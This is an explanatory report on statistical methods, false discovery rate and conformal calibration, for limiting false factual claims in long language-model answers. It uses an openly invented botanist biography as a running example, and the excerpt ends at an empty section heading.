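# Controlling false discovery rates for individual claims in long-form model outputs

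## Long answers, factual claims and the filter that removes some of them

False discovery rate control, applied to a language model, limits how much of a long answer is false. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a request for a biography or a summary of the law with several paragraphs that mix true and false statements in the same confident tone. The methods split such an answer into separate factual claims, give each claim a score that is higher when the claim looks more likely to be true, and remove those that score too low. They use statistics to choose the cut-off, because a user would like to know in advance how many false claims to expect among those that remain. The tools come from two older branches of statistics, multiple hypothesis testing and conformal prediction.

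### Why a single verdict is too coarse

One false statement in a long document can be expensive. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, mentions a lawyer whom an appeals court in California ordered to pay $5,000 for citing a nonexistent case. A public database listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content as of November 2026. Nor does it solve the problem to hand the model the right document: on a leaderboard that the company Vectara published in October 2026, hallucination rates for the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models ran from 6.5 percent up to 19.2 percent. (A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the evidence does not support.)

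The simplest check on a long answer is to grade the whole answer right or wrong, and developers still publish such grades. One of the two factuality measures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is whether a response contains any error. This is reasonable for comparing two models but not much help to someone with a single answer, since a biography with one wrong date gets the same grade as one that is entirely wrong, and the grade does not show which claim is false. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 5 percent chance of being false, an answer with 25 claims would contain at least one false claim 72 percent of the time. A user who rejected every answer containing an error would discard nearly three in four of these answers, even though almost all the claims in them were true.

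Measured progress also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, individual claims from GPT-5.4 were 33 percent less likely to be false than those from GPT-5.2, while full responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain any error. Simple arithmetic gives a similar gap. For answers with 25 independent claims, cutting the error rate per claim by a third, from 6 to 4 percent, lowers the share of answers with an error from 79 to 64 percent, a relative drop of about 19 percent.

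How often individual claims are false depends heavily on what people ask. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined one narrow kind of claim, counting how often five models named software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, at 5.02 percent of mentions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.63 percent. Measured per answer, however, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, at 2.15 percent, mainly because it refused 31.51 percent of the prompts and refusals contain no package names.

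Error rates are much higher on harder questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions and told them to cite a source for their factual claims. With web search on, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, got 33.0 percent of its claims wrong on legal cases, 29.6 percent on research papers and 29.2 percent on medical guidelines. A claim counted as wrong if the reference was bad or the source did not support the content, so a true claim could still count as wrong. On the research questions, 29.5 percent of claims had content the source did not support, while 7.0 percent had bad references, so a reader who checked only that the references existed would have missed most of the errors. On LongFact, however, an older benchmark built on well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1 percent for the GPT-5 family without web search.

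Ordinary use probably falls in between. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers models from 2024 and 2025, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5 percent of claims wrong and o3 got 12.7 percent. With a spread like this, nobody can expect a model's published error rate to hold for their own questions.

### From an answer to a filtered answer

The pipeline begins with an ordinary answer. Next comes decomposition, the step that splits the answer into claims, which a language model usually performs. *It's All Training* (2026) has a compact example. The prompt was "What do you know about Scipio Africanus?", and the answer opened by describing a Roman general and statesman who rose to prominence in the Second Punic War. A second model broke the answer into short statements: that Scipio was a Roman general, that he was a Roman statesman, that he lived from 236 to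 183 BCE, and so on. An answer typically yielded between 5 and 25 of them. "General and statesman" becomes two claims because one half could be true and the other false. (People disagree about where to draw such boundaries, and about what makes a claim false.)

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded the same set of biographies, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both claim by claim and sentence by sentence. About 72 percent of the claims were correct, but only 46 percent of the sentences were. A filter that removed every faulty sentence would also remove many true claims.

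Each claim then needs a score. If a trusted reference text is at hand, a model can compare the claim with it. Often there is none, and the score has to come from the behaviour of the model itself. One of the simplest such scores was also among the best in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. They put the same prompt to the model ten more times. For each new answer, a smaller model estimated the probability that the claim follows from it, and the score is the average:

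score(claim) = (1/m) × [p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ]

Here m is the number of extra answers and pⱼ is the probability that answer j entails the claim. The score is based on the idea that correct claims tend to recur across a model's answers, while invented ones vary. An error that the model makes every time will also get a high score.

Such scores are useful but far from perfect. When one true and one false claim are picked at random, the best scorer for each combination of model and question set ranks the true claim higher 67 to 80 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. Most of the scores also aren't probabilities. A score of 0.84 means that a claim looks better than one with 0.75, not that it has an 84 percent chance of being true.

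The simplest filter keeps every claim whose score is above a threshold and removes the rest. A language model then merges the retained claims into continuous text. Any guarantee applies only to the list of retained claims, so it doesn't cover errors introduced when the model adds or distorts details during merging.

This kind of filtering works on average. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in the Gemini biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. But they measured that improvement by grading the claims afterwards, and a user filtering a new answer has to choose the threshold without any grades.

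### An invented biography with eight claims

This report uses one small example from here on. The person, the scores and the labels in the last column are all invented. Suppose a model writes a short biography of the botanist Tilda Marrowby, and decomposition and scoring produce this list.

| No. | Claim | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marrowby was a botanist. | 0.97 | true |
| 2 | Marrowby was born in 1871. | 0.95 | true |
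| 3 | Marrowby was born in Trieste. | 0.90 | **false** |
| 4 | Marrowby studied in Vienna. | 0.84 | true |
| 5 | Marrowby collected alpine mosses. | 0.75 | true |
| 6 | Marrowby published a field guide in 1909. | 0.55 | true |
| 7 | The field guide won a medal. | 0.35 | **false** |
| 8 | Marrowby died in 1940. | 0.20 | true |

Without a filter, two of the eight claims are false, or 25 percent. A threshold of 0.50 keeps the first six claims, of which one is false, or about 17 percent, but it also removes claim 8, which is true. Retention, the share of all claims kept, is six of eight here, and power, the share of true claims kept, is five of six.

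A stricter threshold can increase the share of false claims. At 0.80 the filter keeps four claims, including the false birthplace, so the error share goes back up to 25 percent while power drops to three in six. The filter removes the birthplace only above 0.90, where just two claims remain. An answer with eight claims or fewer also cannot be 10 percent false, because one false claim in eight is already 12.5 percent. A user who will accept 10 percent is therefore either requiring each short answer to have no false claims or referring to an average over many answers.

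### Each claim as a hypothesis test

Statisticians have a vocabulary for deciding many yes-or-no questions on noisy evidence. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the tester keeps until the data make it hard to believe. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing. For a claim in a model's answer, it is that the claim is false, so the filter retains a claim only when there is enough evidence to reject the idea that it is false. A retained claim is called a discovery, and a retained claim that is false, like Marrowby's birthplace at a threshold of 0.50, is a false discovery.

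The usual measure of evidence against the null hypothesis is the p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the evidence is strong. What defines it is its behaviour when the null hypothesis is true. In that case, for every number t between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t.

If a rule keeps every claim with a p-value of 0.05 or less, each false claim has at most a 5 percent chance of being kept.

The share of retained claims that are false depends on how many of the original claims were true, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that a claim has a 5 percent chance of being false. People often read it that way, and the mistake matters a lot when there are many claims. Suppose a filter lets through five of 100 false claims and keeps three quarters of the true ones. If there were 900 true claims, it keeps 675 of them, and the five false ones are less than 1 percent of what the reader sees. If there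 were only 20 true claims, the same filter keeps 15, and a quarter of the retained claims are false.

For this reason anyone who tests many hypotheses at once also wants to look at the errors among the discoveries. The false discovery proportion, or FDP, is the share of retained claims that are false:

FDP = (number of false retained claims) / (number of retained claims),

and it is zero when the filter retains nothing. For the Marrowby biography it is 1/6 at a threshold of 0.50. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of the FDP. Unless stated otherwise, each answer has its own FDP, and the FDR is the average over answers. The level that a user is willing to accept is the target level, written α, for example 0.10. (There are other ways to read "at most 10 percent false", and they do not amount to the same thing.)

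### Calibration, exchangeability and ranking

Setting a threshold requires a calibration set of past questions and answers. The answers are split into claims, and each claim has a score and a true-or-false label from someone who checked it. Labeling takes the most work. Fan and colleagues recruited two postgraduate students to extract and check the claims in ten answers about research papers. The answers contained a little over 120 claims, and the work took around ten hours.

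The calibration set is informative only if the new case resembles the old ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Loosely, someone who saw all the cases in random order could not tell which one was new. Questions drawn independently from the same stream of users are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the calibration questions concern famous people and the users ask about obscure ones, or if the developer replaces the model between calibration and use.

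Conformal prediction methods use ranking to turn the exchangeability assumption into a guarantee. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and one new case, each with a single number and no ties. Under exchangeability, the new number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is exactly 90 percent. Equivalently, there is a 90 percent chance that the new number does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration number, which the developer knows before the new case arrives.

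With n calibration numbers and a target level α, the developer takes the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. Then

P(new number ≤ k-th smallest calibration number) = k/(n + 1).

This probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by no more than 1/(n + 1), so it is close to 1 − α when the calibration set is large. When the set is very small, the method gives no useful result. For example, with a target level of 0.10 and eight calibration cases, k is nine, but there are only eight numbers to choose from.

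The argument holds regardless of how the language model works or how good the scores are, which is a large part of its appeal. But poor scores push the threshold so high that few true claims are left.

The number to rank depends on the guarantee. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used the lowest threshold for which no false claim remains in the answer at that threshold or any stricter one. For the Marrowby biography, this threshold is just above 0.90, where the filter removes the birthplace. Ranking individual claims instead gives a p-value for each new claim. If the developer has 99 past claims known to be false, and four of them score at least as high as the new claim, then the new claim's p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, provided that the new claim, if false, would be exchangeable with those 99. This condition needs care because false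 claims often cluster within one answer.

A conformal probability is also an average over the calibration sets and new questions that could have been drawn, so it isn't specific to Tilda Marrowby. It could be too optimistic for obscure botanists and too pessimistic for presidents, yet still be correct on average.

A reader of the filtered biography sees six claims without truth labels. A guarantee for this reader might be that all six are probably true, or only that the share of false claims stays below some level on average over thousands of answers. The guarantee might require only exchangeability and correct labels, or it might also require assumptions about how errors within one answer depend on each other.

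## What counts as one claim, and what makes it false

Labeling claims correctly requires deciding where one claim ends and the next begins, and what makes a claim false. We can't make these decisions with statistics, but both change the false discovery proportion (FDP).

### A definition and its hard cases

A claim is a single statement, extracted from an answer, that a checker can use evidence to judge true or false without the rest of the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) adds three tests for a set of extracted claims. The claims must follow from the answer (entailment), they must include everything in it that can be checked and leave out the rest (coverage), and each must keep its meaning when read alone (decontextualization).

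"California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into two claims, one for each state, but one could also extract "at least one state has a ban" and even "California exists". Because this splitting has no natural stopping point, Metropolitansky and Larson don't use the smallness of claims as a criterion.

Claims are harder to identify when a sentence depends on context. "They will update the policy next year" doesn't specify who, which policy or which year. The surrounding text usually makes these clear, but it can't resolve every ambiguity. For example, a sentence that credits AI with progress in two fields at two companies may mean both fields at both companies or one field at each. Metropolitansky and Larson propose extracting a claim only if a group of readers would probably agree on how to read it.

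Hedges and opinions often leave nothing to check. The statement that a treatment "could revolutionize" transplantation is speculation, so it yields no claim. If a sentence describes a neutron star as spinning at "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, only the rotation rate is a claim. Attributions also need care, because a report of what someone believed can be true even if the belief is false. In one error that Metropolitansky and Larson found by hand, a model dropped the attribution to Einstein and stated only that light travels at a constant speed. That statement is still true, but dropping the attribution from a report of a false belief would turn a true claim into a false one.

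The hardest problem to notice is a statement that is true only in context. Suppose an answer states that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense alone, but a checker who finds Smith opposing regulation of healthcare will mark it false. To measure how often this matters, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 11.5 to 13.0 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method. Some of those differences may come from the two searches returning different pages, but missing context can evidently change a verdict.

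People also disagree about whether a sentence contains a claim at all. Three annotators marked which sentences in chatbot answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was only 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

### How the decomposition methods differ

The standard method comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), GPT-3.5 splits a text into short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and another model checks each sentence against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The text's FActScore is the share of these sentences that the source supports. If the null hypothesis is that a claim is unsupported, this score equals one minus the FDP of the unfiltered answer.

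SAFE (2024) kept FActScore's splitting prompt with some added instructions. It added a separate step in which a model rewrites each claim to stand alone, and it checked claims with web searches instead of a fixed source. Also in 2024, VeriScore limited extraction to verifiable claims, and DnD combined splitting and rewriting in a single prompt.

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, checks sentences before splitting them into claims. A language model first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable and removes any parts that aren't. It then looks for ambiguity and discards the whole sentence if the context can't resolve it. Each of these two stages runs three times, and a sentence passes only if at least two runs succeed. Finally, the model writes out the claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

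Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, all with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
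| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same text. VeriScore extracted no claims from about a third of the sentences where annotators saw one, while SAFE extracted claims from 93.5 percent of the sentences where they saw none. Claimify balanced these two errors best, but its developers also designed the tests and used only one dataset.

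Splitting mistakes explain little of this spread. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from their own decomposer by hand and found that 409 were faithful to the answer, 13 needed surrounding context to make sense, and the decomposer had left out only three claims. Careful splitters can still divide the same sentence differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those cases.

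Splitting may not make checking more accurate, either. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had models judge whole texts as supported or unsupported, with and without splitting them first. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50 percent. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting with FActScore's prompt raised a weak verifier's score from 54.8 to 56.9 percent but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0 to 71.1 percent. They sorted the errors behind such losses into omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. FActScore's prompt was especially prone to excessive splitting, and VeriScore's to omitting context.

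Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, which falls as k rises. Splitting lowers the complexity from k₀ to k₁, but it raises the error from other sources from e to E, because there are more searches and the splitter makes mistakes of its own. Splitting therefore helps only if

A(k₁) × (1 − E) > A(k₀) × (1 − e).

In an invented example with e = 0.05 and E = 0.10, a weak verifier that improves from 0.70 to 0.80 on simpler claims rises overall from 0.665 to 0.72, while a strong one that improves from 0.88 to 0.90 falls overall from 0.836 to 0.81.

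Other measurements fit this account. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-4's results barely changed when it checked claims in two to four pieces, at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.0625 when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every piece made almost no difference, and on another dataset, splitting without separate evidence for each piece lowered the score by 0.0672. A filter has to split the answer anyway, but its labels often come from verifiers like these, so when splitting makes the verifiers less accurate, more of the labels are wrong.

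Recent methods mostly try to split text into claims more carefully, though none can determine how many claims a paragraph really contains. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) replaces the fixed prompt with a policy that adjusts how finely it splits, because some sentences contain many more facts than others. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) uses as a baseline, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident. *TriQua* (2026) represents a claim as a base triple, such as (Marrowby, published, field guide), and attaches qualifiers such as the year, so that each detail stays with the fact it modifies. *DecMetrics* (2025) scores the splitting itself, for instance by the probability that the pieces together still cover the original statement.

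### Decomposition sets the denominator

The number of claims matters because it is the denominator of the FDP. The Marrowby biography, filtered at 0.50, has five true claims and one false one, so its FDP is 1/6, or 16.7 percent. Suppose another decomposer splits each true claim in two but leaves the false claim about the birthplace whole. For example, it splits "Marrowby studied in Vienna" into "Marrowby was a student" and "Marrowby's place of study was Vienna". The FDP is now 1/11, or 9.1 percent. A user with a target level of 0.10 would reject the first result and accept the second, even though the text and its error are the same.

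More generally, let there be T true and F false claims, and let a new decomposer turn each true claim into r true ones and each false claim into s false ones. Then

FDP = sF / (rT + sF).

If r and s are equal, the FDP doesn't change. But a false claim seldom breaks into only false parts. "Marrowby published a field guide in 1912" has the wrong year, but the part about publishing a field guide is true. If every claim splits into k parts and each false claim has only one false part, the FDP shrinks by a factor of k. Splitting all six claims in two would give an FDP of 1/12, or 8.3 percent.

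An FDR of 10 percent means little unless the decomposer is named, and the FDRs of two filters aren't comparable if the filters used different decomposers. Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because if a developer applies the same decomposer to the calibration set and to new answers, the guarantee can be valid for the claims it produces even when those claims are trivial.

Adding trivially true claims can also raise a model's score by enlarging the denominator. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write biographies full of such claims. Mistral 7B's FActScore rose from 54 percent for ordinary biographies to 83 percent for the trivial ones, and training it to repeat easy facts gave 78 percent. Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, scored 82 percent with trivial claims. Readers learned less from these biographies, although the measured error rate was much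 lower.

The repair that Jiang and colleagues propose comes between decomposition and checking. It selects the subset of claims with the greatest total weight, under the condition that no selected claim entails another. The weight of a claim c is roughly

w(c) = −log P(c | things true of anyone in the domain),

so "Marrowby was a person" weighs almost nothing and an exact birthplace weighs a lot. With this step, Mistral's trivial biographies fell to 36 percent and its repetitive ones to 22 percent, while the ordinary ones lost only about four points. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1 percent.

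This stops padding, but it doesn't settle how finely to split. The two halves of "general and statesman" are both informative and neither entails the other, so both may stay in the count. One could instead give each original claim a weight of one and divide that weight among its parts. The ten half-claims in the Marrowby example would then weigh five in total, and the weighted FDP would go back to 1/6. That requires agreement on the original units, which only moves the question up a level. (A promise that no retained claim is false avoids the denominator altogether, since one false claim breaks it however many true ones surround it.)

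As a practical safeguard, the developer should freeze the decomposer before seeing any results, publish its prompt, remove claims that repeat or entail one another, and report the number of retained claims next to the error rate. Readers could then at least see a sudden rise in claims per answer.

### Three meanings of "false"

A null hypothesis for a claim can take three forms:

- The claim is false in the world.
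- A reference text contradicts it.
- A reference text does not support it.

If the reference is accurate, every claim it contradicts is false, and every false claim lacks its support. But a claim that the reference doesn't address is neither supported nor contradicted, whether it is true or false.

Suppose a short encyclopedia entry confirms Marrowby's profession, dates and studies, gives Graz as the birthplace, and doesn't mention mosses, a field guide or a medal. Of the eight claims in the unfiltered biography, the entry contradicts one, the birthplace. Two claims are false, the birthplace and the medal. Four lack support in the entry, these two and the true claims about mosses and the field guide. The share of claims counted as "false" is therefore 12.5, 25 or 50 percent, depending on whether the null hypothesis is that a claim is contradicted, false or unsupported.

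A filter that limits unsupported claims therefore also limits false ones, as long as the reference is accurate, but it also removes true claims that the reference omits. A filter that limits only contradicted claims keeps more claims, including any invented ones too obscure for the reference to mention, such as the claim about Marrowby's medal.

Most datasets label claims by whether a source supports them. For biographies, Bouchard and colleagues set aside subjective claims, then had a model compare each remaining claim with the person's Wikipedia article. SAFE has a model compare claims with search results instead, so its labels depend on what the search returns. Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as correct if a reference entails it, and the reference can range from a few Wikipedia pages to all the facts that Google can reach. They note that their guarantee holds for any definition of entailment,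 whether the judge is an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. This makes the method very general, but how meaningful the guarantee is depends on how good the judge is.

Some error labels combine several defects. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims pass. A true statement that doesn't bear on the question therefore counts as an error. This is sensible for a system that answers from documents, but the resulting error rate includes more than false claims.

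Labels for whether a claim is actually true are rarer, because someone has to investigate the claim. Among the datasets that Hu and colleagues used, the political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact probably come closest to having such labels. Labels for contradiction are available in datasets that sort claims into entailed, contradicted and neutral. Users of these datasets have to decide how to treat the neutral claims, and that choice determines which null hypothesis they are testing.

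All three nulls also miss errors that arise only when claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a generated paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines facts about a football figure and a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the paragraph has a FActScore of 100 percent, yet it describes a person who never existed. Adding the missing context ("Dick Hanley, the swimmer, ...") would expose the false claims, but only if the decomposer distinguishes the two people.

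### When the labels are wrong

Whatever the null, a judge will sometimes mislabel a claim, and calibration then controls the wrong quantity. Let R be the number of retained claims in a new answer. Let V be the number of them that are really false, and L the number that the judge would label false. Let M be the number that are false but that the judge would label true. Every false retained claim is in either L or M, so V ≤ L + M. Dividing by R and averaging over answers gives

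true FDR ≤ controlled rate + E[M/R],

with M/R set to zero when the filter retains nothing. In words, the true FDR is at most the rate that the filter controls plus the expected share of retained claims that are false but labelled true. The opposite mistake, labelling a true claim false, doesn't break the bound. It makes the filter stricter than it needs to be, at the cost of some true claims.

The extra term is a share of retained claims, which can be much larger than the judge's overall error rate. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are false and the judge mislabels 30 of those as true, or 3 percent of all claims. If the filter keeps 500 claims, including all 30 mislabeled ones, those 30 make up 6 percent of what the reader sees. The filter is quite likely to keep them if the judge and the score come from similar models, because both will treat a popular misconception as true.

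Two judges can therefore agree on most claims and still leave the error rate among accepted claims uncertain. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded, 200 accepted and 200 rejected for each of four models. The two graders agreed on 89 to 92 percent of claims, compared with 82 to 85 percent of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims. The paper's totals imply that GPT-4o rejected roughly 19 to 32 of each 200 claims that Gemini had accepted. If GPT-4o was right about all of those, 10 to 16 percent of the accepted claims were false. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is the weaker grader on long documents, so the real figure may be lower, but comparing the two models' grades can't determine it. Both models could also make the same errors, which the comparison wouldn't reveal.

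Comparisons with people give mixed results. GPT-4o disagreed with Metropolitansky and Larson on only five of 80 claims when judging whether a claim follows from the text it came from. It disagreed with them on 25 of 806 labels for whether the extracted claims covered a piece of content, and in 24 of those it was too lenient. Neither task involves deciding what is true, which is harder, and Hu and colleagues report much worse results on that question. Without any splitting, the best verifier they tried on Wikipedia claims matched the dataset's labels with a balanced accuracy of 80.0 percent, and GPT-4o mini reached 65.3 percent on ChatGPT's answers to questions of world knowledge. Both are small models from 2024 and had to work with whatever evidence a search returned, so a current model with a good reference should do better, but developers have to measure how much better on their own questions.

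The measurement takes fairly little work, because only one kind of mistake affects the bound. People can recheck a random sample of the retained claims that the judge labelled true. If they find that, on average over answers, 3 percent of retained claims are false but labelled true, a filter with a target level of 0.10 has a true FDR of at most about 13 percent, subject to sampling error. A developer who needs 10 percent could then set the target level to 0.07 and recheck, since a stricter filter retains different claims and the 3 percent figure may change.

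## Four meanings of "at most 10% false"

Even with perfect labels, "at most 10 percent false" can mean at least four things. A filter can satisfy one and fail another by a wide margin, so a published error rate is hard to interpret without its formula.

### The four rates and where they come from

Let R be the number of claims that the filter retains in a new answer, and let V be the number of those that are false. Both vary from answer to answer, and there are four common ways to summarise them:

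- The chance of any false claim, P(V ≥ 1), is the share of answers with at least one false retained claim. Statisticians call it the familywise error rate.
- The per-answer FDR, E[V / max(R, 1)], is the FDP averaged over answers, with max(R, 1) giving an empty answer an FDP of zero.
- The pooled error rate, E[V] / E[R], is the false share of all retained claims from all answers together.
- The exceedance probability, P(FDP > γ), is the share of answers in which more than a tolerated fraction γ of the retained claims is false. The user has to choose both γ and how often an answer may exceed it.

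Different methods control different rates. Conformal factuality, for example, limits the chance that an output contains any false claim, while many calibrated thresholds and p-value procedures limit an FDR.

The standard criterion was the chance of any false claim until Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a less strict alternative. They argued that the number of errors often matters, not only whether there is one, and that a false discovery does less damage among many discoveries than among few. One of their examples was a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart attack treatments. Limiting the chance of any false discovery to 5 percent left three findings, none of them about mortality. Limiting the FDR to 5 percent instead added a fourth, that one treatment reduced mortality.

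The idea of exceedance control is about as old, but usable methods took longer to develop. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, trace the idea to a 1982 paper by N. Victor. They quote two statisticians who wrote in 1988 that they "could not find suitable procedures" for it, and they supply two procedures of their own. *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) also cites methods from 2004.

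### What one rate implies about another

The FDR is never larger than the chance of any false claim. If an answer retains no false claim, its FDP is 0, and if it retains at least one, its FDP is at most 1. The FDP is therefore never larger than an indicator that equals 1 when V ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. Averaging both over answers gives

FDR = E[FDP] ≤ P(V ≥ 1).

A filter that produces a false claim in at most 10 percent of answers also has an FDR of at most 10 percent. But a filter with an FDR of at most 10 percent can produce a false claim in far more than 10 percent of answers, especially when answers are long. If the filter never keeps more than m claims in an answer, a single false claim makes the FDP at least 1/m, so the probability of at least one false claim, P(V ≥ 1), is only guaranteed to be at most m × FDR.

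A similar argument, known as Markov's inequality, links the FDR to exceedance. Whenever the FDP is above γ, the ratio FDP/γ is above 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Averaging gives

P(FDP > γ) ≤ FDR / γ.

This bound is valid but weak. With an FDR of 10 percent, it allows up to half of all answers to be more than 20 percent false. For γ = 0.10, the bound is 100 percent, which is uninformative. To guarantee with this bound that at most 5 percent of answers are more than 10 percent false, a developer would need an FDR of 0.5 percent.

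Lehmann and Romano also give a bound in the other direction. An answer within the tolerance contributes at most γ to the average, and any other answer contributes at most 1. If at most a share α of answers exceeds γ, then

FDR ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × α.

For γ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, this is 14.5 percent, so a filter that meets a fairly demanding exceedance target can still miss an FDR target of 10 percent.

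No such inequality connects the FDR and the pooled rate, because either can be larger. The number of false claims in an answer is R × FDP, and a little algebra then gives

pooled rate − FDR = Cov(R, FDP) / E[R].

When longer filtered answers tend to have a larger false share, the covariance is positive and the pooled rate is higher than the FDR. If every answer retains the same number of claims, the two rates are equal.

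### Ten answers, four error rates

Suppose a service produces ten answers. Nine of them each retain two claims, both true, and the tenth retains 20 claims, of which 10 are false. The chance that an answer contains any false claim is 10 percent. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is zero for nine answers and one half for the tenth, so the average is 5 percent. But 10 of the 38 retained claims are false, so the pooled rate is 26 percent.

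Now reverse the lengths, so that nine answers retain 20 true claims each and the tenth retains a single false one.

| Rate | Long bad answer | Short bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any false claim | 10% | 10% |
| Per-answer FDR | 5% | 10% |
| Pooled error rate | 26% | 0.6% |
| Exceedance probability, γ = 0.10 | 10% | 10% |

At a target level of 0.10, the service with the long bad answer meets the target on every rate except the pooled one, which is far too high. A developer who wanted a flattering number could quote 5 percent for that service and 0.6 percent for the other.

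Longer answers are more likely to contain a false claim, even when the error rate per claim stays the same. If an answer has 40 claims and each is wrong independently with probability 2 percent, the chance that all are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. The other 55 percent of answers contain at least one false claim, although the FDR and the pooled rate are both only 2 percent. Only about 0.1 percent of answers are more than 10 percent false, since that requires at least five errors. To keep the chance of any false claim below 10 percent, the developer could retain at most five claims of this quality per answer, or reduce the error rate per claim to about 0.26 percent.

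Real errors probably aren't independent. In OpenAI's ChatGPT data, 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, roughly 29 percent of responses would contain at least one, but only 4.8 percent had a major error. Some of the gap must come from minor errors, which the 4.8 percent figure excludes. Errors clustering in a few responses would explain more of it, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

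### Are 90 percent of the claims in this answer true?

Someone who reads "at most 10 percent false" above an answer will naturally conclude that nine in ten of its claims are true. To see how far this can be from the truth, imagine three services whose answers all retain ten claims and whose FDR is exactly 10 percent:

- Every answer from service A has one false claim.
- One answer in five from service B is half false, and the others are entirely true.
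- One answer in ten from service C is entirely false, and the others are entirely true.

The reader's conclusion is correct only for service A. No answer from B or C is 90 percent true, and each answer from C is either entirely true or entirely false. But A is also the most likely to include at least one false claim in an answer. The chance is 100 percent for A, 20 percent for B and 10 percent for C.

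A limit on the chance of any false claim can be misread in the same way. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that a 90 percent target in conformal factuality is the probability that the whole filtered response is free of unsupported claims, not the share of its claims that must be true. In the 10 percent of answers that fail, any number of claims may be false.

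Exceedance control comes closest to what the reader wants. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021), a level of (10%, 5%) means that a single use of the method has at least a 95 percent chance of producing at most 10 percent false discoveries. An FDR limit gives no such assurance because, as Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing*, it controls only a central tendency of the FDP.

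Exceedance control is less useful when there are few claims. Hemerik applied it to 4,088 genes, with γ = 0.10 and 95 percent confidence, and got 103 discoveries, of which at most 10 should be false. Limiting the chance of any false discovery to 5 percent gave only 53. With 31 hypotheses about property prices, however, both criteria gave the same 10 discoveries. A typical model answer is closer to the second case. If it retains fewer than ten claims, a single false one means that more than 10 percent are false, so for γ = 0.10 the exceedance probability is the chance of any false claim.

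### Answers that are entirely false, and answers that are empty

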